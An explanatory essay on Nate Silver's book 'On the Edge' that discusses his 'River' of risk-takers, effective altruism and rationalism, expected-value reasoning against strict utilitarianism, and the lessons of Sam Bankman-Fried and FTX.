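# Nate Silver on effective altruism and the rationalist community in On the Edge

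## What is "the River", and why does Silver place effective altruists and rationalists in it?

Nate Silver is an American statistician, election forecaster and poker player. He founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight in 2008, left it in 2023 and now publishes his election model in a newsletter, Silver Bulletin. In August 2024 he published *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything*, a book about people who take calculated risks. The first half is mostly about poker, sports betting and casinos. The second half covers venture capital and cryptocurrency, and then effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. It also covers the rationalist community, a network that formed largely online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around the aim of reasoning well, and the danger from advanced AI, which has long worried many people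 in both groups.

Silver writes about risk-takers as one of them. He was making his living from online poker when Congress passed a law in 2006 that blocked payments to poker sites, and he took up politics because he wanted the legislators responsible to lose their seats. He tells that story in *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, where he also says the book took three years and conversations with about 200 people.

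### The River and the Village

"The River" is Silver's name for people who think in probabilities and take calculated risks. He calls it "a sprawling ecosystem of like-minded people", ranging from low-stakes poker professionals to billionaires in venture capital. He says that most members are not rich, but that rich people are disproportionately likely to belong.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, quotes Silver's account of Riverians' traits, which fall into a cognitive cluster and a personality cluster. Cognitively, Riverians reason analytically and abstractly, draw general rules from what they observe and build explicit models. They also practise decoupling, which means judging a question apart from its social or political context. Silver describes this as separating the art from the artist in *Nate Silver, On The Edge*, a conversation with his former colleague Walt Hickey. In personality,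 Riverians are intensely competitive, want to beat the market and will go against the consensus. Silver includes risk tolerance in this cluster because he considers going against the consensus dangerous for a career, even for someone who is cautious with money.

Silver contrasts the River with a rival elite, the Village, which is his name for the liberal establishment in academia, media and government. Most people belong to neither. He told Hickey that Villagers decide by consensus, avoid risk and punish people who say the wrong thing. Riverians complain that Villagers let their politics get in the way of their expertise, while Villagers think Riverians are naive about politics, especially about Donald Trump. Silver thinks the criticisms on both sides are mostly true.

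Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Silver for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, considers the use of expected value the River's most important trait. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Village and River at the Poker Table*, a review in The Daily Economy, gives the example of a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and costs $20 on tails. Its expected value is (0.5 × $100) + (0.5 × −$20), or $40, so a Riverian takes the bet, knowing that it will lose half the time.

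Poker players have to estimate probabilities themselves. In one hand from the book, quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), the professional Tom Dwan must decide whether to call a large bet from an opponent named Wesley. Calling was correct if Wesley was bluffing at least 25 percent of the time, which implies that Dwan stood to win three times the amount of the call. Silver imagines Dwan starting with an estimate of 20 percent, raising it to 24 on a tentative reading of Wesley's state of mind, and then to 29 because of details such as how quickly Wesley put his chips in. For every dollar of the call, those estimates give an expected loss of 20 cents, a loss of 4 cents and a gain of 16 cents. Silver jokes that he must decline the application of any reader who finds this way of thinking alien.

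Silver's acquaintances divided the same way over his 2016 presidential election forecast. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29 percent chance of winning, while prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him about 17 percent. Anyone who believed Silver's forecast could therefore pay about 17 cents for a bet worth 29 cents by his estimate. After Trump won, the Village blamed Silver for a bad forecast, while people in the River thanked him for the money they had made betting.

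### Oxford, the Bay Area and the internet

Effective altruism developed over several years in several places. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued in 1972 that people in rich countries have much the same duty to save a starving stranger abroad as to pull a drowning child out of a pond. In 2007 two hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, started GiveWell to find the charities that achieve the most per dollar. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, and the Oxford group settled on the name "effective altruism" the same year. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Wiblin, who was involved early, remembers effective altruism as an attempt to keep what was good in that view and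 drop the parts that almost nobody accepts.

The rationalist community grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with machines more intelligent than people. From 2006 he wrote a long series of blog posts on probability, bias and belief, now known as the Sequences. He had come to think people needed better habits of reasoning before they could think clearly about AI. His readers gathered on the website LessWrong from 2009, and later around the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Many moved to Berkeley.

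Silver told Wiblin that effective altruism and rationalism both came out of small networks, mainly in Oxford, the Bay Area and online, and that profiling 10 or 12 people would cover most of their intellectual history. These people knew one another but brought different interests and views, including prediction markets, animal welfare, enthusiasm for technology, some socialism and a wish to discuss genetics freely. He thinks the two movements are "in some ways less alike than people assume", and that they ended up together partly because their members drank coffee together or grew up on the same internet.

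Personal ties also link effective altruists and rationalists to the gamblers. Silver mentioned to Hickey a couple of friends who went from poker to effective altruism and then to managing investments, and *Quick Notes on Nate Silver's On the Edge*, by a forecasting enthusiast, remarks on how large a part poker players have in EA. So Silver had two reasons for telling Cowen that effective altruism and rationalism lie "further upstream" in the River. People in these groups reason alike, tending to put numbers even on things that are hard to quantify, and some people belong to more than one group.

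Mowshowitz, who talked to Silver himself, lists Silver's main sources for the part of the book on AI. They include Yudkowsky, Alexander, Sam Altman (the chief executive of OpenAI), an OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Of these, Yudkowsky has the bleakest view of AI. According to Bayesian Investor, Silver finds him too attached to one big idea and prefers the wider range of outcomes that Cotra considers. Altman is an example of expected-value thinking at the highest stakes. In 2022 he told Silver that AI might go catastrophically wrong and that the likely benefits justified the risk. Silver, quoting from memory, credits Habryka with saying that in 2022 effective altruism "felt like the world's biggest trust bubble". Silver also spoke five or six times with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire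 and EA donor whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023.

Mowshowitz's list covers only one part of the book, but Yudkowsky, Alexander and Habryka are all rationalists first, and nobody on the list is known for work on global poverty, which receives much of EA's money. This may have influenced the contrast Silver goes on to draw.

### Reserved altruists and outspoken rationalists

Silver describes EAs as reserved, well spoken and anxious about public relations, and rationalists as people who say what they think. Wiblin says a friend wished this were true but wondered which EAs Silver had been talking to. Wiblin himself thinks the distinction is "somewhat real". He says rationalists care much less about how they look to the general public and are more willing to say something offensive.

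He also gives a strategic reason for EA reticence. EAs want to concentrate on a few problems, such as poverty, factory farming and AI, and they would lose credibility by quarrelling about something else without making progress on those problems. Silver would still like them to speak more freely. He told Wiblin that stating an unpopular idea is often "an act of altruism", provided that the idea is not dangerous, because many people may privately hold the same view but be afraid to voice it.

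*Quick Notes* quotes a line from the book that calls EAs "too concerned with appearances", without saying whether the complaint is Silver's or someone else's. But it also quotes Silver as writing that both groups have "a catholic appetite" for controversy, which fits poorly with the picture of a cautious movement. The contrast is probably best read as a rough difference between two sets of norms, with many individual exceptions, including the acquaintances of Wiblin's friend.

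### How a gambler learns

Silver himself considers EAs odd Riverians. He told Cowen that they have the analytical skills but are less competitive, which makes them unusual if treated as a separate camp. He told Wiblin that most of them really are unselfish. He means this as praise but also sees it as a handicap, because of how gamblers find out they are wrong.

A poker player who believes that opponents bluff more often than they do will call too many bets and lose money. Over thousands of hands, she learns from her losses that her model is off. Sports bettors and traders learn the same way. A donor who overestimates what a charity achieves does not suffer for the error, and the people it affects may live on another continent or not exist yet. Silver argues that EAs learn less than gamblers do about the limits of models because they lack "skin in the game", a personal stake in the outcome.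 Somebody offers a figure as a back-of-the-envelope guess and later becomes committed to it, or the warning gets lost as others repeat the figure. He thinks EAs are also too trusting of people, because they lack poker players' experience with clever people on winning streaks who turned out to be frauds.

The argument is stronger for some of what EAs do than for the rest. GiveWell relies heavily on randomised trials, which can reveal an ineffective programme about as clearly as a losing season reveals a bettor's bad strategy. But if a donor funds work to lower the risk of human extinction and humanity survives, the donor still cannot tell whether the grant helped. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, which both communities have taken up with enthusiasm, are a partial substitute for that feedback because they score people's guesses, though they do this best on questions that resolve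 soon.

On Silver's evidence, personal stakes don't guarantee good judgement either. Venture capitalists wait 10 or 15 years for some results. He told Hickey that the leading firms spread their bets so widely that they have good years and great years but never a bad one, and he doubts that they take much risk at all. He also warns of "winners' tilt", the overconfidence that follows a couple of unlikely successes. By his estimate, the best poker player in the world would win a World Series of Poker event with 10,000 entrants about once in a thousand attempts, so a single victory is very weak evidence of skill. People need a lot of feedback to learn from it, and founders and investors who depend on a few enormous bets get nearly as little as the altruists do. Silver still counts these founders and investors as central members of the River.

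### Does the category hold together?

Donald Trump is competitive and likes risk, but Silver excludes him from the River because he has shown "little of the capacity for abstract, analytical reasoning" that Riverians share (The Daily Economy, *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating*). Silver includes EAs, who are nearly the opposite case because they have the reasoning but not much of the competitiveness. Membership therefore seems to depend on the cognitive cluster, while the personality cluster describes the typical member. Silver doesn't say this himself, but on this reading EAs and rationalists have a secure place in the River.

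Mowshowitz, who calls himself a fellow inhabitant, is "definitely convinced the River is real" and that it includes most of the groups Silver names. He also says that every book of this kind needs a "fake framework" to tie its chapters together. His main objection is that two elites leave out most of the country. Trump's supporters hate the Village and find the River alien, so he adds a third group for them, the Wilderness, and a fourth, the People, for everyone who is just getting on with life. Richard Hanania (2024), in *The Village and the River*, also counts rationalists and EAs as Riverians, but describes Riverians more darkly, as more megalomaniacal than Villagers and more likely to achieve great things or destroy the world.

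Less friendly critics mostly attack the book's construction. *Nate Silver’s Latest Doesn’t Glitter* (National Review, 2024) finds useful insights but no unifying theme. The Daily Economy's reviewer of the poker and AI halves calls the book an "ill-constructed mess", granting that the River and the Village are well defined but finding it muddled when Silver divides people again into foxes and hedgehogs, and into mavericks and mediators. The reviewer also makes a point that bears on the River as a category, which is that professional poker players make tightly constrained bets that let them keep playing, and never stake everything. If so, skill at poker may tell us little about people who reason about the end of civilisation. Dave Karpf similarly objects that Silver celebrates the gambling economy with no notion of systemic risk, the danger that many separate bets create for everyone.

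Bayesian Investor, who usually counts himself an EA, says the book mostly describes his tribe. He finds the River a valuable concept, though he advises against looking for a more rigorous definition than a list of traits. He would put less emphasis on the love of risk, since he himself tolerates the stock market's risk for financial security. He also thinks Silver makes effective altruism look more utilitarian than it is. He writes that a few committed utilitarians such as Singer helped start the movement, but that people who reject pure utilitarianism have mostly decided where the money goes. He suspects that he and Silver disagree about the name "effective altruist" mainly because they are looking at different parts of the movement.

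## Why does Silver accept expected-value reasoning but reject strict utilitarianism?

In *On the Edge*, Silver uses the case of a poodle named Dakota to argue for putting numbers on hard choices. Dakota got loose in Brooklyn on 16 February 2018 and ran along the F train tracks. Officials turned off the power, and trains to Manhattan stopped for about an hour until police caught the dog two stations away, according to the Associated Press (2018). CBS News reported that the transit authority re-routed the line for that hour (*Poodle On Tracks Prompts F Train Service Changes, Delays*, 2018). Either way, as Silver told Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview, somebody had to decide how much delay to impose on how many commuters for the sake of one dog.

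Suppose, for illustration, that the stoppage delayed 10,000 passengers by 20 minutes each, that an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, and that stopping the trains raised Dakota's chance of survival from 50 to 100 percent. The passengers lost about 3,333 hours, worth about $67,000, to save half a dog's life in expectation. The officials therefore acted as if Dakota's life were worth at least $133,000. Had they kept the trains running, they would have acted as if it were worth no more than that. If re-routing kept the average delay down to five minutes, the figure falls to about $33,000. The officials could make this trade without doing any arithmetic. Silver adds that one of the passengers might be an emergency worker on the way to a hospital, so the delay could lead to a person's death.

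People who run a railway can't avoid choices like this, but the example doesn't settle what they should count. Expected value averages over outcomes once somebody has decided what each outcome is worth. Silver accepts this averaging but has doubts about the claims that strict utilitarianism adds to it: that only wellbeing has value, that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and that the right act is always the one with the highest total.

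Silver is most comfortable with calculation when the differences are enormous. He told Wiblin that a donation for malaria nets in Africa must do something like 100,000 times as much good as one to Harvard's endowment, even if the estimates for nets are somewhat generous. A tenfold error wouldn't change that ranking. He would also like governments to do more cost-benefit analysis, since they spend far more than charities do. He gives the example of COVID vaccines, which Britain offered to the oldest people first because the risk of death rises steeply with age. The United States used a complicated framework for balancing equity against benefit, which Silver said "didn't really make any sense".

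Silver would keep this utilitarian government within the limits of individual rights. On Conversations with Tyler, he described himself as "more of a libertarian than a strict utilitarian". He then said that if he were in charge of gambling, he would probably ban slot machines, which he considers deliberately addictive, and allow almost everything else. So he gives rights a lot of weight but accepts that a large enough harm can outweigh them.

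### Bankman-Fried's button

In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian. He said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, meaning they should care about the average outcome and not how widely outcomes vary.

As Silver tells it, Bankman-Fried would repeatedly press a button with even odds of destroying the world or making it slightly more than twice as good. If "slightly more than twice" means 2.1 times and the present world has a value of 1, one press has an expected value of (0.5 × 2.1) + (0.5 × 0), or 1.05, a gain of 5 percent. Ten presses raise the expected value by about 63 percent, but the world survives only if all ten go well, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The entire expected gain comes from that one case, in which the world ends up about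 1,668 times as good as before. When Silver told the story to Cowen, he put the multiplier at 2.00001, so each press would carry a 50 percent chance of destroying the world for an expected gain of 0.0005 percent.

Bankman-Fried's recorded words are more guarded. Cowen offered him a bet with a 51 percent chance of a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, an expected gain of 2 percent. Bankman-Fried first stipulated that the two Earths must not interact, because otherwise people might have colonised the second one anyway. He then defended the bet as a "pure hypothetical", without plainly saying yes. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence". Publishers Weekly's 2024 review of *On the Edge* simplifies this to say that Bankman-Fried would wager the destruction of the world on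 a coin toss.

Silver thinks Bankman-Fried was fairly serious about this, because Bankman-Fried said much the same about his own life. Wiblin had taken it for the sort of thing people say in philosophy seminars. Silver told Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, that Bankman-Fried considered anyone unwilling to risk ruining their life a wimp. In a passage of *On the Edge* that Mowshowitz quotes, Bankman-Fried says that a person who never misses a flight is spending too much time in airports. Silver half agrees about flights, but only because the consequences of missing one are "usually quite tolerable". Mowshowitz adds that nobody would apply the same reasoning to surviving a skydive.

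### Why the Kelly criterion doesn't settle it

Gamblers have a standard protection against ruin, the Kelly criterion, which is a formula for how much of a bankroll to stake on a favourable bet. It gives the fraction that makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets. At the odds above, a bettor who stakes a fraction *f* of her bankroll multiplies it by 1 + 1.1*f* if she wins and by 1 − *f* if she loses. Long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithms of those two numbers:

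½ log(1 + 1.1*f*) + ½ log(1 − *f*)

The bankroll's long-run growth rate is highest when the fraction staked on each bet is *f* = 0.1/2.2, or about 4.5 percent. With that stake, a typical bankroll roughly triples over a thousand bets. A bettor who stakes everything each time has a 99.9 percent chance of going broke within ten bets. Most gamblers find even the Kelly stake too bold and prefer a quarter to a half of it. Silver says this twice in the book, by Varma's count in *Art of risking everything*.

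The Kelly formula suits a person who wants her own money to last and grow, so this doesn't show that Bankman-Fried merely got his sums wrong. Varma imagines a crowd of founders who each stake everything on a separate venture with a positive expected value. Nearly all of them are ruined, but the rare survivor becomes so rich that the group's average wealth exceeds that of a group of careful Kelly bettors. Someone who cared only about the total might prefer the reckless group.

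The button is a harsher case because there is only one world, and no other world's good luck can make up for its loss. Still, a risk-neutral utilitarian can insist that a 1 in 1,024 chance of a world 1,668 times as good is worth taking. A Kelly bettor in effect treats every doubling of her wealth as an equal gain, however rich she already is. That is sensible for money, but whether a second billion happy lives matter less than the first billion is a moral question that facts about bankrolls can't settle.

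The case against pressing therefore has to come from ethics. One argument is that nobody may gamble with the lives of people who haven't agreed to it. Another is that a good average is not enough when the worst outcome is terrible. The physicist Sean Carroll raised this second argument, which he credits to the philosopher Lara Buchak, when he introduced Silver on his podcast at Preposterous Universe. Silver's own rule is to maximise expected return as long as the risk of ruin stays very low. He adds that condition to expected-value reasoning rather than deriving it from there. Jim Lynch, a retired actuary who reviewed the book, complains that "bet-it-all bros" ignore the probability of ruin. But an expected-value calculation already includes ruin as one possible outcome, so the dispute is over whether to give it extra weight.

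In his real finances, Bankman-Fried failed even by his own standard. Wiblin points out that a billion dollars would have paid for many of the unusual causes he cared about, and that with ten billion he would have struggled to find anything else to fund. Even to a perfect altruist, a second fortune was worth much less than the first, so risking one to double it made no sense. Silver calls him "a pretty bad EV maximiser". Wiblin concludes that people should check expected-value estimates against common sense and the opinions of others. He also suggests that Bankman-Fried may have had the wrong values, since a decent person would have put a massive penalty on stealing in the calculation. I think both of Wiblin's explanations are compatible with using expected value as a tool.

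### Ten loved ones and eleven strangers

Silver uses a thought experiment to object to impartiality, the rule that equal interests count equally whoever has them. He asks readers to name the ten people who matter most to them, then proposes killing those ten painlessly to save eleven random people from around the world. Other things being equal, a strict utilitarian has to accept, because the trade saves one more life than it takes.

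Hardly anyone would accept, but the example mixes partiality toward friends with reluctance to kill. Many people would also refuse to kill ten strangers to save eleven others, even though partiality plays no part in that choice. A lifeboat that can reach either ten friends or eleven strangers would be a better test of partiality. Most people would presumably still go to their friends, so Silver's point survives, though this version is less horrifying and therefore less persuasive.

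Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, admits that he is "too selfish to accept the utilitarian answer". He sees a big difference between being altruistic with 10 percent of his income and in every decision. He also questions the argument for impartiality, because people may agree to treat one another equally within a small group without accepting equality as a universal principle. Singer observes that people often can't explain why those nearby deserve more help than strangers on another continent, and concludes that they must treat both groups equally. McCluskey thinks that inference rests mainly on intuition. Silver's thought experiment also rests on intuition, so neither argument is conclusive.

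McCluskey adds that EAs themselves don't agree on how far impartiality extends, such as whether it includes insects or AI descendants centuries from now. He cares a bit about people in distant galaxies millions of years in the future, but he cares more about the people in his life.

Silver's complaint is mostly about private life. He praises British officials for treating citizens impartially in the vaccine queue, and he would presumably be appalled if they had put their own relatives first. It is consistent to want governments to treat people impartially and parents to favor their own children.

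### How much is enough?

In *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, Neri quotes the principle behind Singer's 1972 drowning child argument: if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. The difficulty is that the principle applies again after each donation. Someone who has just given $100 can usually give another $100 without losing anything as important as what the money would do for a very poor family, and so on until she is quite poor herself.

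Silver dislikes the guilt this produces. As he reads Singer, a person who gives a little, feels good about it and goes out for a nice dinner with a bottle of French wine should still feel guilty about the dinner. He prefers a compromise between common sense and Singer's view, and he thinks the custom of giving a tenth of one's income is a fairly good one. Singer has since written that effective altruism need not involve self-sacrifice, and that the best result is one in which the giver flourishes too. That makes the life sound more attractive, but it leaves open when a donor who isn't flourishing may stop giving.

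Wiblin replied that effective altruism was meant to leave out such demands, because the unpleasant parts of utilitarianism were never "load-bearing". The movement kept the idea that it is good to help others when doing so brings them a very large benefit and takes very little sacrifice, and he hopes it also added a ban on stealing and other terrible acts. Silver agreed in principle, but said that the current movement still contains more of Singer's utilitarianism than he wants to accept.

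According to McCluskey, Silver leans towards a "moral parliament", in which a person gives several ethical theories seats in proportion to how plausible she finds them, and their delegates bargain over what to do. Utilitarians would hold many seats in Silver's parliament, but not a majority. McCluskey sees a similar leaning in the people who decide where EA money goes.

### Elephants and neurons

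Silver also thinks strict utilitarianism is too complicated to put into practice. He thinks people need simple rules of thumb that work reasonably well, although he told Wiblin he wasn't sure which ones he would choose. One difficulty is that some harms are easier to count than others. During the pandemic, television channels showed running totals of COVID cases and deaths, but nobody displayed a total for loneliness or lost schooling. Another difficulty is that small errors matter more when options are close. Donating to malaria nets does so much more good than donating to Harvard's endowment that errors in the estimate hardly matter. But once the easy gains run out and donors are choosing between options that look almost equally good, a small error in a model can turn an apparent gain into a loss.

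Utilitarians have long answered that their theory defines what makes an act right and need not be the method people use to decide. A utilitarian can follow rules of thumb whenever calculation would lead to worse results. That answer saves the theory, but Silver worries about what happens when people do calculate.

Silver's example is estimating how much animals matter by counting their neurons. An elephant has roughly three times as many neurons as a person, so this method makes one elephant worth more than one human. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, so there is reason to doubt that the raw count measures a capacity for welfare. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Silver asked whether the idea was MacAskill's but moved on without getting an answer, so his remark is not evidence that MacAskill holds it.

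Silver fears that people will become committed to guesses like this one. An absurd result like the elephant's ought to make people re-examine the assumption that produced it. But anyone who gives money to both animals and people is already trading one against the other, as the subway officials did, and a rough number that others can criticise may be safer than a weighting nobody has written down.

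### What happens to people who never favour their own

Silver's most unusual objection comes from game theory, which he considers more important to the book than expected value. An expected-value calculation can treat the rest of the world as fixed, but in game theory other people notice what a person is doing and adjust. Silver argues that in a world of 8 billion people, anyone who leaves herself open to exploitation will eventually be exploited. He compares strict altruists to a football team that plays for fun against a team that trains to win. If governments rescue banks from bad bets, some banks will learn to make them, and if a movement tolerates intellectual dishonesty, dishonest people will rise in it. He told Cowen that without some partiality "everything just falls apart on some level".

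Suppose that when one person helps another, the helper loses 1 point and the other person gains 3. If two people help each other, each gains 2. If one of them freeloads, the freeloader gains 3 and the helper loses 1. Among people who help everyone unconditionally, freeloaders always do best, so others have a reason to copy them. But if helpers refuse anyone who has cheated them before, a freeloader gains 3 from each partner only once. Two helpers who keep meeting gain 2 each time, so by the second meeting each has gained 4, compared with the freeloader's 3.

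This example supports being wary of cheats, which is different from favouring one's own group. An impartial altruist can check references and audit accounts, and EAs who had done more of both might have been less exposed to Bankman-Fried. The argument is also weak against the giving Silver most admires, because children who receive malaria nets aren't competing with the donor. Wiblin noted that the argument naturally implies EAs should draw clearer boundaries and do more for the people inside them, and that this would also attract criticism.

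This is also an odd objection to utilitarianism. Losing a competition wouldn't show that a group's values are wrong. If the worry is that altruists who are defeated will stop doing good, a utilitarian has good reason to share it and to defend the movement for the sake of the strangers it helps.

The theory Silver finds most attractive is itself a kind of utilitarianism. He told Wiblin that he was "almost ready to endorse" rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if generally followed. This view addresses several of his complaints. A rule against killing protects his ten loved ones, a rule that parents look after their own children probably makes children better off overall, and many people could keep a rule of giving a tenth. Everyone's wellbeing still counts equally when choosing the rules, but people don't have to weigh it equally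 in every daily decision.

Wiblin raised the familiar philosophical problem of how specific the rules should be. "Don't steal" seems a good rule. "Don't steal unless it will save a life" may be better, and "unless it will save a life and nobody will find out" may look better still. Adding every exception that improves the result eventually leaves a rule that covers a single situation, which amounts to judging each act separately. Wiblin didn't know how to fix this, though he thought rule utilitarianism was vastly better in practice.

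Game theory offers a partial fix. If everyone knew that the rule allowed secret theft in a good cause, nobody would trust anyone with money, so the exception makes the rule worse. But Silver oversimplifies when he describes rule utilitarianism as "solving for the equilibrium". In the example above, helping everyone unconditionally is the best rule if everybody follows it, but it isn't an equilibrium, because each person gains by freeloading. Silver needs rules that still work when some people break them. Helping only those who help back is one such rule, but anyone who followed it strictly would have to stop buying malaria nets for strangers.

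## What does Silver think goes wrong when effective altruism grows?

Silver worries about what happens when EAs apply their method to questions much harder than whether to buy malaria nets, and when a circle of friends becomes a large movement with a lot of money. He doesn't want anyone to stop buying the nets. When Wiblin asked him in the 80,000 Hours interview whether any philanthropists or career advisers did better than the ones EA has produced, the only rival he could name was the Gates Foundation.

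### When the bargains run out

On Carroll's podcast at Preposterous Universe, Silver called working out how effective a charity is "a reasonably tractable problem". He thought a team of smart people could produce tangible answers in a year, such as an estimate that malaria nets save a life for about $5,000.

Silver's experience as a gambler makes him expect trouble as effective altruism grows. The first people to analyse a betting market carefully find large mistakes in the odds. Then competitors arrive and the advantages shrink, until a bettor with a slightly wrong model loses money without knowing it. Silver told Wiblin that people don't realise how quickly this happens.

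Suppose a programme costs $100 and an analyst estimates its benefits at $105, a gain of 5 percent. If she has overestimated the benefits by 10 percent, they are worth about $95, and the programme does less good than it costs.

Choosing among close options makes the problem worse. If ten programmes each produce exactly $100 of benefits for $100, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 percent too high or too low, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one programme will appear to produce $110. A donor who funds whichever looks best will nearly always expect a gain but only break even.

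Charity differs from gambling in an important way, though, because a bettor's advantage disappears when rivals take the money, whereas if rival donors buy all the malaria nets, the children still get them, which is what the first donor wanted. Picking the wrong programme also matters little when the options are almost equally good. Silver says that poker players are often indifferent between two plays, and that choosing at random can then help. The serious mistake would be to fund a nearly worthless programme while good ones still need money. Silver didn't think EA's charity work had reached that stage by 2024. When Wiblin asked about Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement, Silver said it was probably still doing a lot of good.

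### From charities to civilisation

Work to prevent human extinction has a different problem, because both the possible gains and the possible errors are enormous. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a project she thinks will lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that saves eight lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. If the true reduction is one in 100 billion, each life costs $12.5 million. If the project accidentally raises the risk, every extra dollar does harm. Silver mentioned this last possibility to Wiblin, since some people argue that research meant to make AI safe also speeds up its development.

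Counting future people changes the answer again. If extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives, even the smaller reduction in risk saves 100 lives in expectation, at $10,000 each, close to the cost of saving a life with bed nets. So the project looks excellent or terrible depending on numbers nobody can check.

Cowen objects more generally to reasoning on this scale. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), another episode of Conversations with Tyler, he suggested that utilitarianism is "only a mid-scale theory". He thinks it works for questions like rent control and tariffs but fails when people use it to run their own lives or to decide the fate of all nature. MacAskill found this cut-off arbitrary. If saving ten lives is better than saving one, he saw no reason for the same logic to fail at a thousand, a million or a billion.

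MacAskill suspects that the trouble comes from multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values. Anyone who does that without limit must let a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinitely good heaven outweigh everything else, and he admits he stops before that point. Cowen replied that some paradoxes don't involve probabilities. One is the "repugnant conclusion", that a big enough population with lives barely worth living is better than trillions of people living in bliss.

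Silver also favours the middle of the scale for more practical reasons. He told Wiblin that utilitarian thinking about "medium-scale governmental problems" may be neglected. He asked why a subway station costs 20 times as much in New York as in Paris, and suggested lobbying governments to pay officials more and cut bureaucracy. MacAskill's objection doesn't apply to this proposal, which doesn't depend on a theory about where moral reasoning breaks down. The cost of a station can be measured, unlike the cost of slightly lowering the chance of extinction.

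Silver still wants EAs to work on the largest questions. When Wiblin offered him an imaginary $10 billion to donate, his ideas included planning how to rebuild society after a nuclear winter and backing up the Internet Archive. Wiblin guessed that about half of EA-inspired giving goes to global health and wellbeing, and the rest to more speculative causes such as AI and new pandemics. Silver would add more causes to that list than he would remove.

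### How trust fails in a large group

Everyone can know everyone else in a group of 12 people, which contains 66 pairs, but members of a group of 5,000, which contains about 12.5 million, have to rely on what others tell them. As Wiblin put it, people in a large group no longer know who is trustworthy and start to want different things from it.

Recommendations help only if somebody has checked. If one careful check catches half of all frauds, five independent checks would miss only about 3 percent. But if one person checks and four others repeat her verdict, a newcomer hears five recommendations and the group still misses half the frauds. Silver told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that something like this happened with Bankman-Fried. People saw him with Bill Clinton, Tony Blair and Anna Wintour, saw his company's name on a basketball arena in Miami, heard praise from the investment firm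 Sequoia Capital, and assumed that somebody had vouched for him. This is probably what Habryka had in mind when he called EA a "trust bubble" in 2022, since buyers in a housing bubble also take confidence from one another.

Bankman-Fried ran FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrency, and had earlier co-founded a trading firm, Alameda Research. By Silver's account, he was one of EA's two major funders, along with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Confino reports that when some of Alameda's bets failed, Bankman-Fried covered them with FTX customers' deposits. FTX collapsed in 2022. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

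Silver interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried before, during and after FTX's bankruptcy. When they met in the Bahamas in December 2022, Bankman-Fried had resigned as chief executive but could still see the exchange's live trading records. Silver was shocked to realise that Bankman-Fried was imagining FTX reopening with himself in a central role. A few months before the trial, at Bankman-Fried's parents' home in California, Silver asked him whether he would accept a plea deal with a two-year sentence. Bankman-Fried said he would have to think about it. Silver believes that Bankman-Fried's decision to testify added 10 or 15 years to his sentence.

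There had been warnings about Bankman-Fried well before this. Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda with him, was one of many people who left the firm before FTX existed. Silver told Wiblin that she considered Bankman-Fried a liability. Later, when he was running FTX from the Bahamas, few people around him were likely to challenge him. Silver told Carroll that Bankman-Fried lived in an isolated compound, that his girlfriend ran the trading firm and that his parents worked for the company. Silver thinks EA tends to recruit "true believers", whereas a savvy gambler who hears of a wonderful bet asks why anyone is offering it.

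Other signs pointed to poor judgement more than dishonesty. Bankman-Fried spent millions supporting Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress. According to McCluskey, Silver blames Bankman-Fried for Flynn's defeat because the spending looked weird and annoyed people. McCluskey didn't understand at the time what had gone wrong, but he trusts Silver's knowledge of elections.

Bankman-Fried also hosted a donor dinner at Eleven Madison Park, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan with three Michelin stars. Silver, who calls himself a New York foodie, said he could have suggested somewhere equally good, a little cheaper and less likely to produce an embarrassing headline. He wondered whether Bankman-Fried was showing off. Wiblin pointed out that the book also calls EA too austere, and that a movement can attract both complaints whatever it spends. An expensive dinner is weak evidence of fraud, since many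 honest fundraisers choose expensive restaurants.

### Could anyone have known?

Silver reports that Scott Alexander defended the movement by saying nobody could have known Bankman-Fried would turn out to be a once-in-a-generation fraud. Silver told Wiblin that people who specialise in assessing risk ought to assess the risks to their own movement. Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy in his main business, not in a secret life that only a detective could uncover, and he talked openly about gambling with the world.

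Alexander's defence is fairly strong on the fraud itself. Sequoia had professional investors and its own money at stake, and it praised Bankman-Fried too. Silver, who thinks poker players are good at spotting frauds, interviewed Bankman-Fried before the collapse. According to McCluskey, Silver saw signs that FTX might fail but none that Bankman-Fried was committing crimes.

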